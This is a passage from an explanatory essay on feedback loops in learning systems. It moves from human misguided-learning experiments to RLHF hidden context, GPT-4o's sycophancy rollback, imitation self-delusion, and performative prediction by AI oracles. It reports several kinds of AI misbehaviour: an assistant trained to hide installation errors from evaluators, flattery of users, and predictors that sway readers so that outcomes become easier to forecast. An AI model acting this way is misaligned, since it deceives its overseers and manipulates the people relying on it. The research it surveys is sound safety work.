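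The instructor's error, by contrast, persists even though the instructor uses praise and criticism all the time, which gives the data plenty of variation. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a misspecified learner who never stops experimenting can still stay wrong, in a way that depends on the learner's own actions. However, the instructor's records do contain evidence of the mistake. Among students who were praised, those who performed best at first declined the most, which a fixed effect of praise can't explain.

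### Tests in the laboratory

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the theory on 171 men, mostly students, in Bonn. The participants took an IQ test and estimated how they ranked. A week after the test, they tried to guess whole numbers between −10 and 10, with four guesses at each number. After a guess they saw their payoff, which was

20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × distance between guess and number)

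plus a small random amount. Rank runs from 0 to 1. Participants had printed tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted each payoff, so they could consider any rank they liked. A man who overrated his rank would find the payoff disappointing and, if he trusted his estimate, conclude that the number was low.

Before the task, 79 men overrated their rank, by about 30 percentiles on average, and 79 underrated theirs. In half the rounds, each payoff reflected the latest guess. In the other half, every payoff reflected the first guess, so later guesses brought no new information. The figures show how far the average guess was above or below the true number. (Everyone had instructions to guess 0 first.)

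| Group and feedback | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, feedback on every guess | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident, feedback on first guess only | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Underconfident, feedback on every guess | +3.1 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Underconfident, feedback on first guess only | +3.4 | +3.0 | +3.1 |

With fresh feedback, overconfident men moved further from the truth, while underconfident men corrected about half of their first error. Without it, neither group moved much. Overconfident men's second guesses already differed by 0.6 between rounds with and without fresh feedback, even though the information was the same at that point, so the change from the second guess to the fourth is the better measure. Fresh feedback lowered that change by 1.19, about two-thirds of what the theory predicted. Most of the overconfident men's error was present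 by the second guess, and the feedback loop added a smaller amount.

The spiral is harder to see in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020), an online experiment. The researchers recruited 226 people and analysed the 189 who passed their checks. Participants took five short verbal reasoning tests, and a computer counted only half of their correct answers. They knew it rejected a fixed share of correct answers, but not how large a share. After each test, they bid for the chance to take another with fair marking, and the researchers used the bids to infer what share participants thought the computer accepted.

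After both the first test and the fifth, people who had overestimated their score behaved as if the computer accepted about 31% of correct answers, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The figure was about 4 percentage points lower in the rounds between. In a statistical model that adjusts for each person's previous belief, the estimated effect of repeated learning was 5 points over the experiment. Overconfident participants also cut the time they spent on each test by 14 seconds more per round than the others did, but the evidence for this is weak. Marray and colleagues found no clear sign of the predicted pattern among the other participants, of whom there were only 40.

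Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, gave people far more opportunity to learn. His 128 participants invested in a project of unknown quality over 1,000 periods, with profit given by

(ability + investment) × quality − investment² / 2

where ability was 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, depending on how they ranked in an IQ test. The best investment equals the project's quality. Özyılmaz counted people as overconfident only if they gave no probability at all to their true rank or any lower one, which 42 did. By the end, these participants invested about 10 points too little on a scale of 0 to 100, while the others were close to the best investment on average.

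Half of the participants got feedback on their own investments, and the other half on a fixed investment of 100. According to the theory, the first group should have done worse, because their own mistakes would lower the profits they learned from. Halfway through, the overconfident people in that group were 7.7 points further below the best investment than those in the other group, but this could have been chance. By the last decision, they were 1.6 points closer to it. Özyılmaz concludes that learning from one's own actions did not worsen the error.

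The test was not very sensitive, though. For someone with an ability of 40 who is sure it is 60, and whose project has a quality of 50, the theory predicts a final investment of about 44 with the fixed feedback and 40 with their own. The standard error of the final comparison was 4.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 4.

In all three experiments, overconfident people blamed outside conditions for disappointing results. The evidence that acting on this belief makes it steadily worse is weaker. Such a spiral was clear only in the Bonn experiment, where participants had just four guesses at each number.

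### When people notice

The theory assumes that the manager never questions her own ability, but some participants in experiments did question theirs. In Bonn, the average overconfident man overrated himself by 29 percentiles before the task and by 16.5 after it, and 18% of the group ended up with an accurate estimate. In Özyılmaz's experiment, 22% of overconfident participants came to give their true rank some probability after 1,000 periods. People who got feedback on their own investments revised their beliefs about themselves somewhat more, which may be why they didn't end up further from the best investment, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Both experiments also gave participants a table showing what each possible rank would imply. Few people have such a table at work, and it may have prompted some participants to reconsider.

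Self-esteem accounts for part of the resistance. Götte and Kozakiewicz repeated their experiment with 155 other participants, whose payoffs depended on a stranger's IQ rank instead of their own. People who overrated the stranger ended up, on average, 1.14 closer to the true numbers than people who overrated themselves. They were also more likely to correct their estimate of the rank, and 27% ended up accurate. However, people who underrated themselves corrected their estimate more readily than people who underrated the stranger. Some misguided learning remained even when the rank was a stranger's.

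People can also miss evidence because they don't look for it. In the theory of channelled attention, developed by the economists Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein, people attend only to information that is relevant under their current model. An error can then last indefinitely if that information gives them no reason to doubt the model, even if other available information would refute it. For example, an instructor who believes that praise has one fixed effect needs only the average change after praise, and has no reason to check whether the change was larger for the best students.

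People may also leave before the evidence builds up. In the theory, an overconfident manager who becomes pessimistic enough about her team may quit a job that a realistic manager would keep. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that someone who moves often can keep attributing results to new circumstances and so learn slowly about their own ability.

### How far the comparison with trained models goes

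The main parallel is mathematical. Developers often fit models by minimising logarithmic loss, which, with enough data, selects the same parameters as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A model without H among its inputs therefore satisfies the second condition of a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because it is the best available fit to data that dep ​end on how people act. It can also pass the same kind of check as the manager. The refitted radiotherapy model was perfectly calibrated because its predictions matched the results of the care they had led to.

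The first condition, that the action be the best one given the belief, carries over less well. The manager holds the belief and chooses the action herself, but in a hospital, developers fit the model and doctors decide what to do, often with private information that can offset a bad forecast. The tutors in the invented school followed a fixed rule that nobody had derived from a goal. Systems like these can have stable points that are not Berk-Nash equilibria, and the theory's results about the size of the damage don't automatically apply to those points.

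Self-esteem doesn't bias a statistical model, so the Bonn results for strangers' ranks are probably a better guide to its behavior than the results for participants' own ranks. But a model can't do what 22% of Özyılmaz's overconfident participants did, because retraining changes its parameter values without adding tutoring or intensive care to its inputs. A developer has to add them, and developers have little reason to try when the forecasts are accurate.

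The theory also assumes that every mistaken action lowers the result, which is why the manager's pessimism reinforces itself. In hospitals and schools, an overly pessimistic forecast can instead prompt extra help that improves the result, which makes the loop gain negative.

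## AI systems trained on human feedback and human records

In the examples so far, people influenced the recorded results, which were mostly events such as a death or an exam pass. Many AI systems learn directly from human judgements and actions, such as which of two answers a reviewer preferred or what an expert did next. The judgement or action is then the recorded result, and unrecorded influences on it distort what the system learns.

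Developers have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers so that preferred ones tend to score higher. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

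P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

This allows for random slips, but it leaves no room for reasons that vary from one rater to the next.

### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions they were following or what day it was. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The customers mostly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

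Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 point of benefit from reading about a grant they can't get, and the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant then benefits customers by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out, so that answer gets the higher score. The comparisons would be the same if that 20% gained 1,000 points, because raters say only which answer is better, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

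They also prove what the reward model learns instead. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer:

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a preferred to b)

A Borda count can choose one answer when most raters prefer another. Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, B wins with an average of 1.4 points to A's 1.2.

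| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score. Without C in the comparisons, A would have won. A would also win if the majority pretended to like B least, since A's average would stay at 60% and B's would fall to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

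The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs of answers equally often. In practice, an earlier version of the chatbot often writes the answers, which affects which pairs raters can compare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the links between voting theory and machine learning, repeats the Borda result and notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF the possible answers are practically endless and the model changes while developers collect the data. If the admissions chatbot stops mentioning grants, later raters will seldom see an answer that does, so they will have few chances to correct the mistake.

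Hidden context does no damage if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Careless raters are therefore less of a problem than raters with different needs.

The researchers' partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data didn't show which criterion each rater had used. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

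| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both combined, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both combined, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that raters disagree about. The ranges alone didn't help. The penalty is sensible when the disagreement is about harm, but it wouldn't necessarily help the poorer students, since raters disagree about the grant too. The experiment tested only reward models from 2023, not chatbots trained with them.

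### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In the admissions example, raters had information that the reward model lacked. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, where the AI system has information that its evaluators lack. An assistant may run many commands or read many web pages while the user sees only a short log. Evaluators have to guess the rest, but standard RLHF treats their feedback as if they had seen everything.

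In one of the paper's cases, an assistant installs graphics drivers, then either stops or tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. If it tries, it can log any errors or hide them. Working drivers earn 1 point and working CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides it. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

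The table gives the average value of each choice in two settings.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Value to an evaluator with 50% suspicion | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Value to an evaluator with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
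| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the best choice is to log errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the assistant's results look better to evaluators than the results of the best behaviour would, and that evaluators overestimate them by more.

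In the second setting, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop before trying it. But a suspicious evaluator who sees no attempt assumes the assistant is hiding something, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation and show the failure. This is overjustification, in which the assistant makes the evaluator underestimate its work less but does the work less well. The paper compares the assistant to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

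The main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same log. If the behaviour that scores highest under RLHF isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal behaviour doesn't score highest under RLHF, then the highest-scoring behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Training that rewards whatever looks good is enough to produce this result, even if the system has no intent to deceive.

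In this example, the assistant benefits from hiding errors if suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues treat suspicion as fixed. If suspicion instead depended on the assistant's actual behaviour, the incentive could switch back and forth, as with the tutors under the 70% rule. Evaluators who discovered hidden errors would become suspicious, the assistant would learn to log its errors, and a log showing no errors would again suggest that none had occurred.

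A possible correction is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the learning process. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly, and it led to the best behaviour in three of four toy cases where standard RLHF had failed. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Real evaluators' beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a list of them. As evidence that the problem goes beyond toy cases, Lang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024 in which language models became deceptive after training on feedback from evaluators who had only a partial view or limited time.

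### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was too eager to please. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

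OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

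A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but not why they liked it or whether the advice turned out well, so a reward signal built on it can't separate a correct answer from a pleasing one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post published a few days earlier, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says the company already used thumbs ratings in training, which suggests that the update gave them a new role rather than introducing them.

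OpenAI has confirmed that it added the signal, but it calls its explanation of the effect an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". Neither post compares models trained with and without the new signal, or states how much weight the signal had, so readers can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, how much came from the other changes, and how much was there before.

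Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. These results were good, as were the company's offline tests. But a model trained to win approval should do well when users are asked whether they approve, just as the pneumonia models did well on patients treated under the same habits. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. It had no release check for sycophancy and has since promised to add one.

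Later papers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, calls it a predictable result of preference labels that reward affirmation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose training data and methods are fully public. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, while models learn to predict text and then to copy example answers. An experiment in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also shows that sycophancy can arise without user ratings. Tuning models to sound warmer raised their error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user stated a belief.

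These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account. If the main reward signal was restraining sycophancy, the model must already have had some tendency toward it, which the update could have released. But the training of GPT-4o isn't public, so a study of open models can't settle what happened in April 2025. Outsiders can't inspect the training of the newest commercial models either, so it is unclear how strongly user ratings affect them.

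### Copying people who knew more

Before developers use any ratings, they train a language model to predict text that people wrote. They can also train systems to copy recorded actions, such as driving or moving a robot arm. The people in these records often acted on information missing from the records, like the doctors who could tell at the bedside which patients were severely ill. A system that copies their actions without that information can end up treating its own actions as evidence of what they knew.

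*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. From these records, a model correctly learns that opening either box is followed by a prize.

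The trouble starts when the model does the choosing. It picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one half the time, and then predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is one half. In the notation of causal inference,

P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

where "do" means that someone carries out the action without the expert's reasons for it. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, but the model's choice isn't. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting mistake a self-delusion.

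Over several rounds, the mistake can reinforce itself. In another of their examples, a player repeatedly chooses one of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts by assigning each machine a 20% probability of being the best.

Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own play as the expert's, the odds that machine 3 is best go up by a factor of 6 (0.6 / 0.1), because the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best machine as when it isn't. The loss then cuts the odds by a factor of 3 (0.25 / 0.75). Together, the two updates double the odds, so the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. If the imitator ignored its own choice and learned only from the loss,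 the probability would fall to about 8%.

With this error, every losing play on a machine makes that machine look better. In one of the paper's simulated runs, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only 5 times, although machine 1 was the best. In another it mostly played machine 2, and in the third it found machine 1. When the researchers corrected the calculation, all three runs ended up mostly playing machine 1. Three runs of each kind illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it happens.

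*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the same thing happens in language models. If a model has not learned who wrote a research paper, it may output a guess such as "Maxwell" when asked. That name becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next words. People who state a name confidently in writing have usually looked it up, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. This may be one cause of persistent false statements, but the paper's experiments used small models and simple games, so they don't show how much it contributes in a full-sized chatbot.

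More records of the same kind wouldn't help, but the problem shrinks when the model's other inputs show what the expert knew. For example, the model's own guess hardly matters if the model can see the title page of the research paper.

### Learning from the consequences

Ortega and colleagues propose a correction that requires an expert during training. The model chooses an action, the expert says what they would have done in that situation, and training moves the model towards the expert's choice. The model's own action stays in the history but is never treated as something the expert did. The expert must know the hidden fact. Old records are not enough, because if the model opens box 2 in a case where the recorded expert opened box 1, the record doesn't show what should happen next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from records alone as an open problem.

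Douglas and colleagues argue that an expert isn't needed if the model can act and see the results. In their example, a trader with private information buys shares that are about to rise and sells shares that are about to fall. A model trained on these trades predicts that both buying and selling will make a profit. When it trades without that information, it loses money half the time. If developers retrain it on its own trades and their results, it learns that its chance of a profit is 50%. This works because the model chose without knowing anything about the shares, so its choices are unrelated to which way the price will go, much as in a randomised trial.

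Retraining a model on its own output corrects its errors only if the data includes the results of what it did. The retrained trader improves because its data records a loss after half of its trades. A million unchecked claims about Maxwell generated by a language model would contain no such correction. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers add a lot of a language model's own text to its training data, relearning from that text only confirms the model's biases.

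Douglas and colleagues tested their argument on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings were always the same, but the last five varied at random, and only the experts in the records knew them. After training on expert play, the model greatly overestimated the chance that its own attempts had opened the lock. The researchers then retrained it on those attempts, marking the unsuccessful ones as failures. The gap between the predicted and actual chance of success, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining gave it no information about the five varying settings. The expert records were still useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

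They also describe a related problem that arises when the records don't show how skilled the people were. In a three-round card game, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever happens next. A player who starts with a diamond always wins by playing two more diamonds, and otherwise loses. If the records come from people playing at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that copies winners will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would always follow a diamond with two more and so win.

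Retraining the model on its own wins gradually fixes this. The share of games it starts with a diamond goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches an optimal strategy if the game has a limited length and a finite number of situations and moves, the only reward is a win or a loss at the end, and the starting model gives every move some chance. The proof ignores sampling error. Their formal analysis of private information like the trader's covers only a single hidden fact.

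RLHF also trains a model on its own outputs, so it may reduce these problems in chatbots. But the model learns from raters' approval, and raters can reward answers that flatter them or contain errors they missed. How much retraining helps therefore depends on what the feedback measures.

### Labels made with a model's help

Whether a padlock opens doesn't depend on what a model predicted, but a person's label can if they saw the model's suggestion first. For example, a hospital might train a model on doctors' diagnoses, show its suggestions to the doctors, and then retrain it on the diagnoses they make with its help. The suggestions don't change which illnesses the patients have, but they can make the recorded diagnoses more or less accurate.

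Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe this loop with a function that takes a model's quality and returns the quality of the decisions people make when using it. They assume that each new model reproduces those decisions perfectly. Quality never falls from one round to the next if people always do at least as well as the model's suggestions, and never rises if they always do the same or worse. In both cases it eventually settles. Between these extremes there can be several stable points, some much better than others.

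A company that compares its model only with human labels can't tell what level of accuracy the model has reached. Suppose doctors using a model have an accuracy of 30% plus 0.6 times the model's accuracy. If the first model is right 90% of the time, their diagnoses are right 84% of the time. The next model learns to reproduce those diagnoses, and the doctors' accuracy falls to about 80% and then 78% in the following rounds, eventually settling at 75%. In every round, the new model agrees perfectly with the diagnoses it was trained on.

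To measure the function for a real task with a known right answer, the researchers used the knapsack problem, in which people pick from 18 items to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. They analysed data from 1,289 of the 1,408 participants. Each person solved ten problems, with up to three minutes for each. Some had no help, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

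| Suggestions | Average quality of the suggestions | Average quality of people's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Worst model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Best model | 92% | 92.6% |

People improved on the worst model by about 17.5 percentage points. They improved on the best model by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance, so Sühr and colleagues treat 92% as a stable point. An extra 20 points of model quality raised people's results by only about 3 points, so the loop gain, in the sense used for the tutors, is small (roughly 0.16). If people's results rise linearly with model quality between the worst and best models, a model that started at 72% would reach 89% after one retraining and 92% after two.

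People sometimes submitted the worse of two solutions, their own or the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. If they had always submitted the better one, the stable point would have been higher. Performance bonuses made little difference in a separate test without suggestions, where people scored 89.7% with no bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with bonuses of different sizes.

The loop is an extrapolation, because the researchers measured only one round. They trained the six models on optimal solutions rather than participants' answers, and they filled in the gaps between the models with straight lines. A later model trained on human answers might make different mistakes, which people might find harder to spot. Bad suggestions were also unusually easy to correct in this task because the screen showed a solution's total value, whereas a doctor looking at a suggested diagnosis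 has no such number.

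## Whether training rewards a predictor for influencing people

In the invented school, retraining could push the gap between the groups to an extreme, but nothing in the training compared that extreme with other possible results. Some training objectives do reward influence. If a predictor is scored on what happens after people read its prediction, it can score higher by predicting more accurately or by influencing people in ways that make the result easier to predict.

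*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Ordinary training on the results keeps moving the forecast for these patients back and forth across the 70% line, as happened with the tutors who helped everyone below a threshold. If developers refitted the model completely each year, its forecast would alternate between 90% and 20%, and on average 55% of these patients would die.

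A process that searched for the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, taking the hospital's response into account, would settle on exactly 70%. The hospital would then withhold the extra care, 90% of the patients would die, and the expected squared error would be 0.13. A forecast just above 70% would cut deaths to 20% but raise the error to about 0.41.

### Two answers that both come true

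*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies this problem for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Some researchers have proposed oracles as a safer form of advanced AI because oracles don't act on their own. The oracle states a number x, and people read it and react, so the result depends partly on x. The loss is the squared difference between x and the result.

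A bank run, as in Merton's parable, fits this set-up. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability x that a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read it, and the actual probability becomes

f(x) = x − 1.5 × (x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

An answer x is self-confirming if f(x) = x, which holds at 10%, 60% and 90%. If a run counts as 1 and no run as 0, the expected squared error of a self-confirming answer is x(1 − x).

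| Published probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

The bank will probably survive if the newspaper publishes a 10% chance of failure and probably fail if it publishes 90%, but both forecasts have the same loss. The loss doesn't include the depositors' savings, so minimising it doesn't favour the better forecast.

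If developers keep refitting the model to the latest results, its final forecast depends on its first one. A first forecast below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one above 60% drifts up to 90%. Both endpoints are stable, and refitting doesn't favor either.

Readers may not reject the bad answer either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, makes this point about share prices. Shareholders as a group would prefer the price to rise, but any one of them who reads that it will fall does better to sell. Similarly, a depositor who reads "90%" does better to withdraw, even though depositors as a group would prefer the bank to survive.

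### The disputed incentive

The difference between the two kinds of loop shows up in the slope of the loss. If the newspaper publishes x, the expected squared error is x² + f(x)(1 − 2x), and its slope is

2(x − f(x)) + (1 − 2x) × f′(x)

where f′(x) is how much the actual probability moves per unit of change in the forecast. The term 2(x − f(x)) comes from the forecast being wrong, and disappears at a self-confirming answer. The term (1 − 2x) × f′(x) comes from influence. When readers move towards the forecast, it favours raising any forecast above 50% and lowering any forecast below 50%, because that makes the result more certain.

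Supervised training fits a model's outputs to recorded results. It treats each result as a fixed number, so its updates use only 2(x − f(x)) and omit the term for the prediction's influence on the result. The dispute is over whether a system trained this way could still behave as if that term were included.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, dramatised the question in a 2019 short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a company with a general-purpose prediction machine. An intern argues that many questions have several self-fulfilling answers and that the machine will have to pick one somehow. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs towards what happened, so it isn't searching for a self-fulfilling prophecy, though it might drift into one or go round in circles. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing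 events that others failed to foresee. Demski has said he doesn't confidently stand behind any of the characters' views.

The best argument that ordinary training won't teach a predictor to influence people is that it has no way to reward influence. Paul Christiano made this case in the comments on Wei Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, saying that most commonly used algorithms roughly optimise performance within one episode, such as a single question and answer. Wei Dai added that a change to the model that worsens today's answer in order to make tomorrow's easier raises today's loss, so gradient descent (training by small steps that reduce the loss) should remove it. The argument is stronger for historical data, because the results were fixed before the model existed.

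*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used a simple task to test whether training rewards a predictor for influencing what it predicts. A model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less at the next step and becomes easier to predict. Models trained by gradient descent alone did not learn to do this. Many models did when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many models at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This method compares scores after several steps, so it favours models that made their own later predictions easier.

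In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. The researchers tried to prevent this by repeatedly moving models between separate copies of the environment, so that no model would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. A company that tries several versions of a product on separate groups of users and keeps the one that predicts clicks best may unintentionally be applying a similar kind of selection.

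The opposing case concerns how a capable model generalises. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that training on historical data gives a model no incentive to account for its own influence. Such training also gives it no incentive to ignore that influence, because the data contain no case in which the model's prediction could have mattered. The data probably include people reasoning about how forecasts change events, and a model that has learned to reason this way might apply it to its own forecasts. It might then look for a forecast that would remain true after publication. If there are several, the one with the most certain outcome gives the best accuracy, but that outcome may not be good for people.

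An appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* similarly argues that if a model trained on historical data has an accurate picture of how the world would respond, and tries to match its prediction to it, only self-confirming answers are consistent with that picture. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Hubinger also suggested that models with goals that extend beyond the current episode might be simpler, and so easier for training to find.

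These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what training updates reward and the other is about what a model might do without that reward. Krueger and colleagues' tests support the claim about updates, but the models they tested were far too simple to reason about the people reading their predictions. Training on results that follow published predictions is an intermediate case. It rewards a model for anticipating readers' reactions, since this reduces its errors on new questions, but not for making results more certain. An incentive to do that would have to come from selection between models, or from a model that searches for the best score by itself.

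### Why accurate-looking scores reward inaccurate forecasts

The usual way to get good probabilities from a forecaster is to use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating what one actually believes. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both examples. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the result.

Suppose instead that the probability of an event is 10% plus a fifth of the published forecast. The only self-confirming forecast is 12.5%, with an expected squared error of about 0.109. A forecast of 0% lowers the probability to 10% and the error to 0.100. The inaccurate forecast gets the better score because it makes the event less likely, and unlikely events are easier to predict.

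In the bank example, a predictor gets the lowest squared error, 0.054, by publishing a 100% chance of a run. The actual probability is then 94.6%. The two self-confirming answers have equal scores, but a search over all possible answers picks the 100% forecast, which is inaccurate and worse for depositors than either of them.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, even when readers' reactions are mild enough to leave only one self-confirming answer. Under fairly general conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. They also limit how far it can be from the truth:

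distance between forecast and actual probabilities ≤ L × |g| / γ

L is the most that the actual probabilities can move per unit of change in the forecast. The other two quantities depend on the scoring rule, which sets the expected score of an accurate forecast. If that score is plotted against the forecast, |g| is the steepness of the curve at the forecast in question, and γ is how sharply the curve bends. For squared error with two possible outcomes, the forecast can be wrong by at most L/2. In the example above, L is 0.2, so the limit is 10 percentage points, which is also the actual error.

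With two outcomes, some scoring rules can make this error arbitrarily small if L is known. But they penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Under the rule in the paper's proof, halving the permitted error squares the ratio between the penalty near two-thirds and the penalty near one-half. A model trained this way might predict precisely around two-thirds but poorly around one-half. The researchers prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when L is small, the lowest bound on the error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to L.

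The researchers also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using randomly generated reactions and a squared-error score. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities (median 0.076) and 0.15 from the self-confirming forecast. The problem therefore isn't confined to contrived cases, but these distances depend on simulated reactions that were random and often strong, and real readers may react much less.

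### Predictors that compete

A hospital could avoid the 70% problem by asking for predictions under intervention, meaning the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. Each prediction already specifies the hospital's choice, so the forecast can't change the result through that choice. But the hospital observes only the result of the option it takes, so a predictor can improve its score by steering the hospital towards the option whose result is easier to predict.

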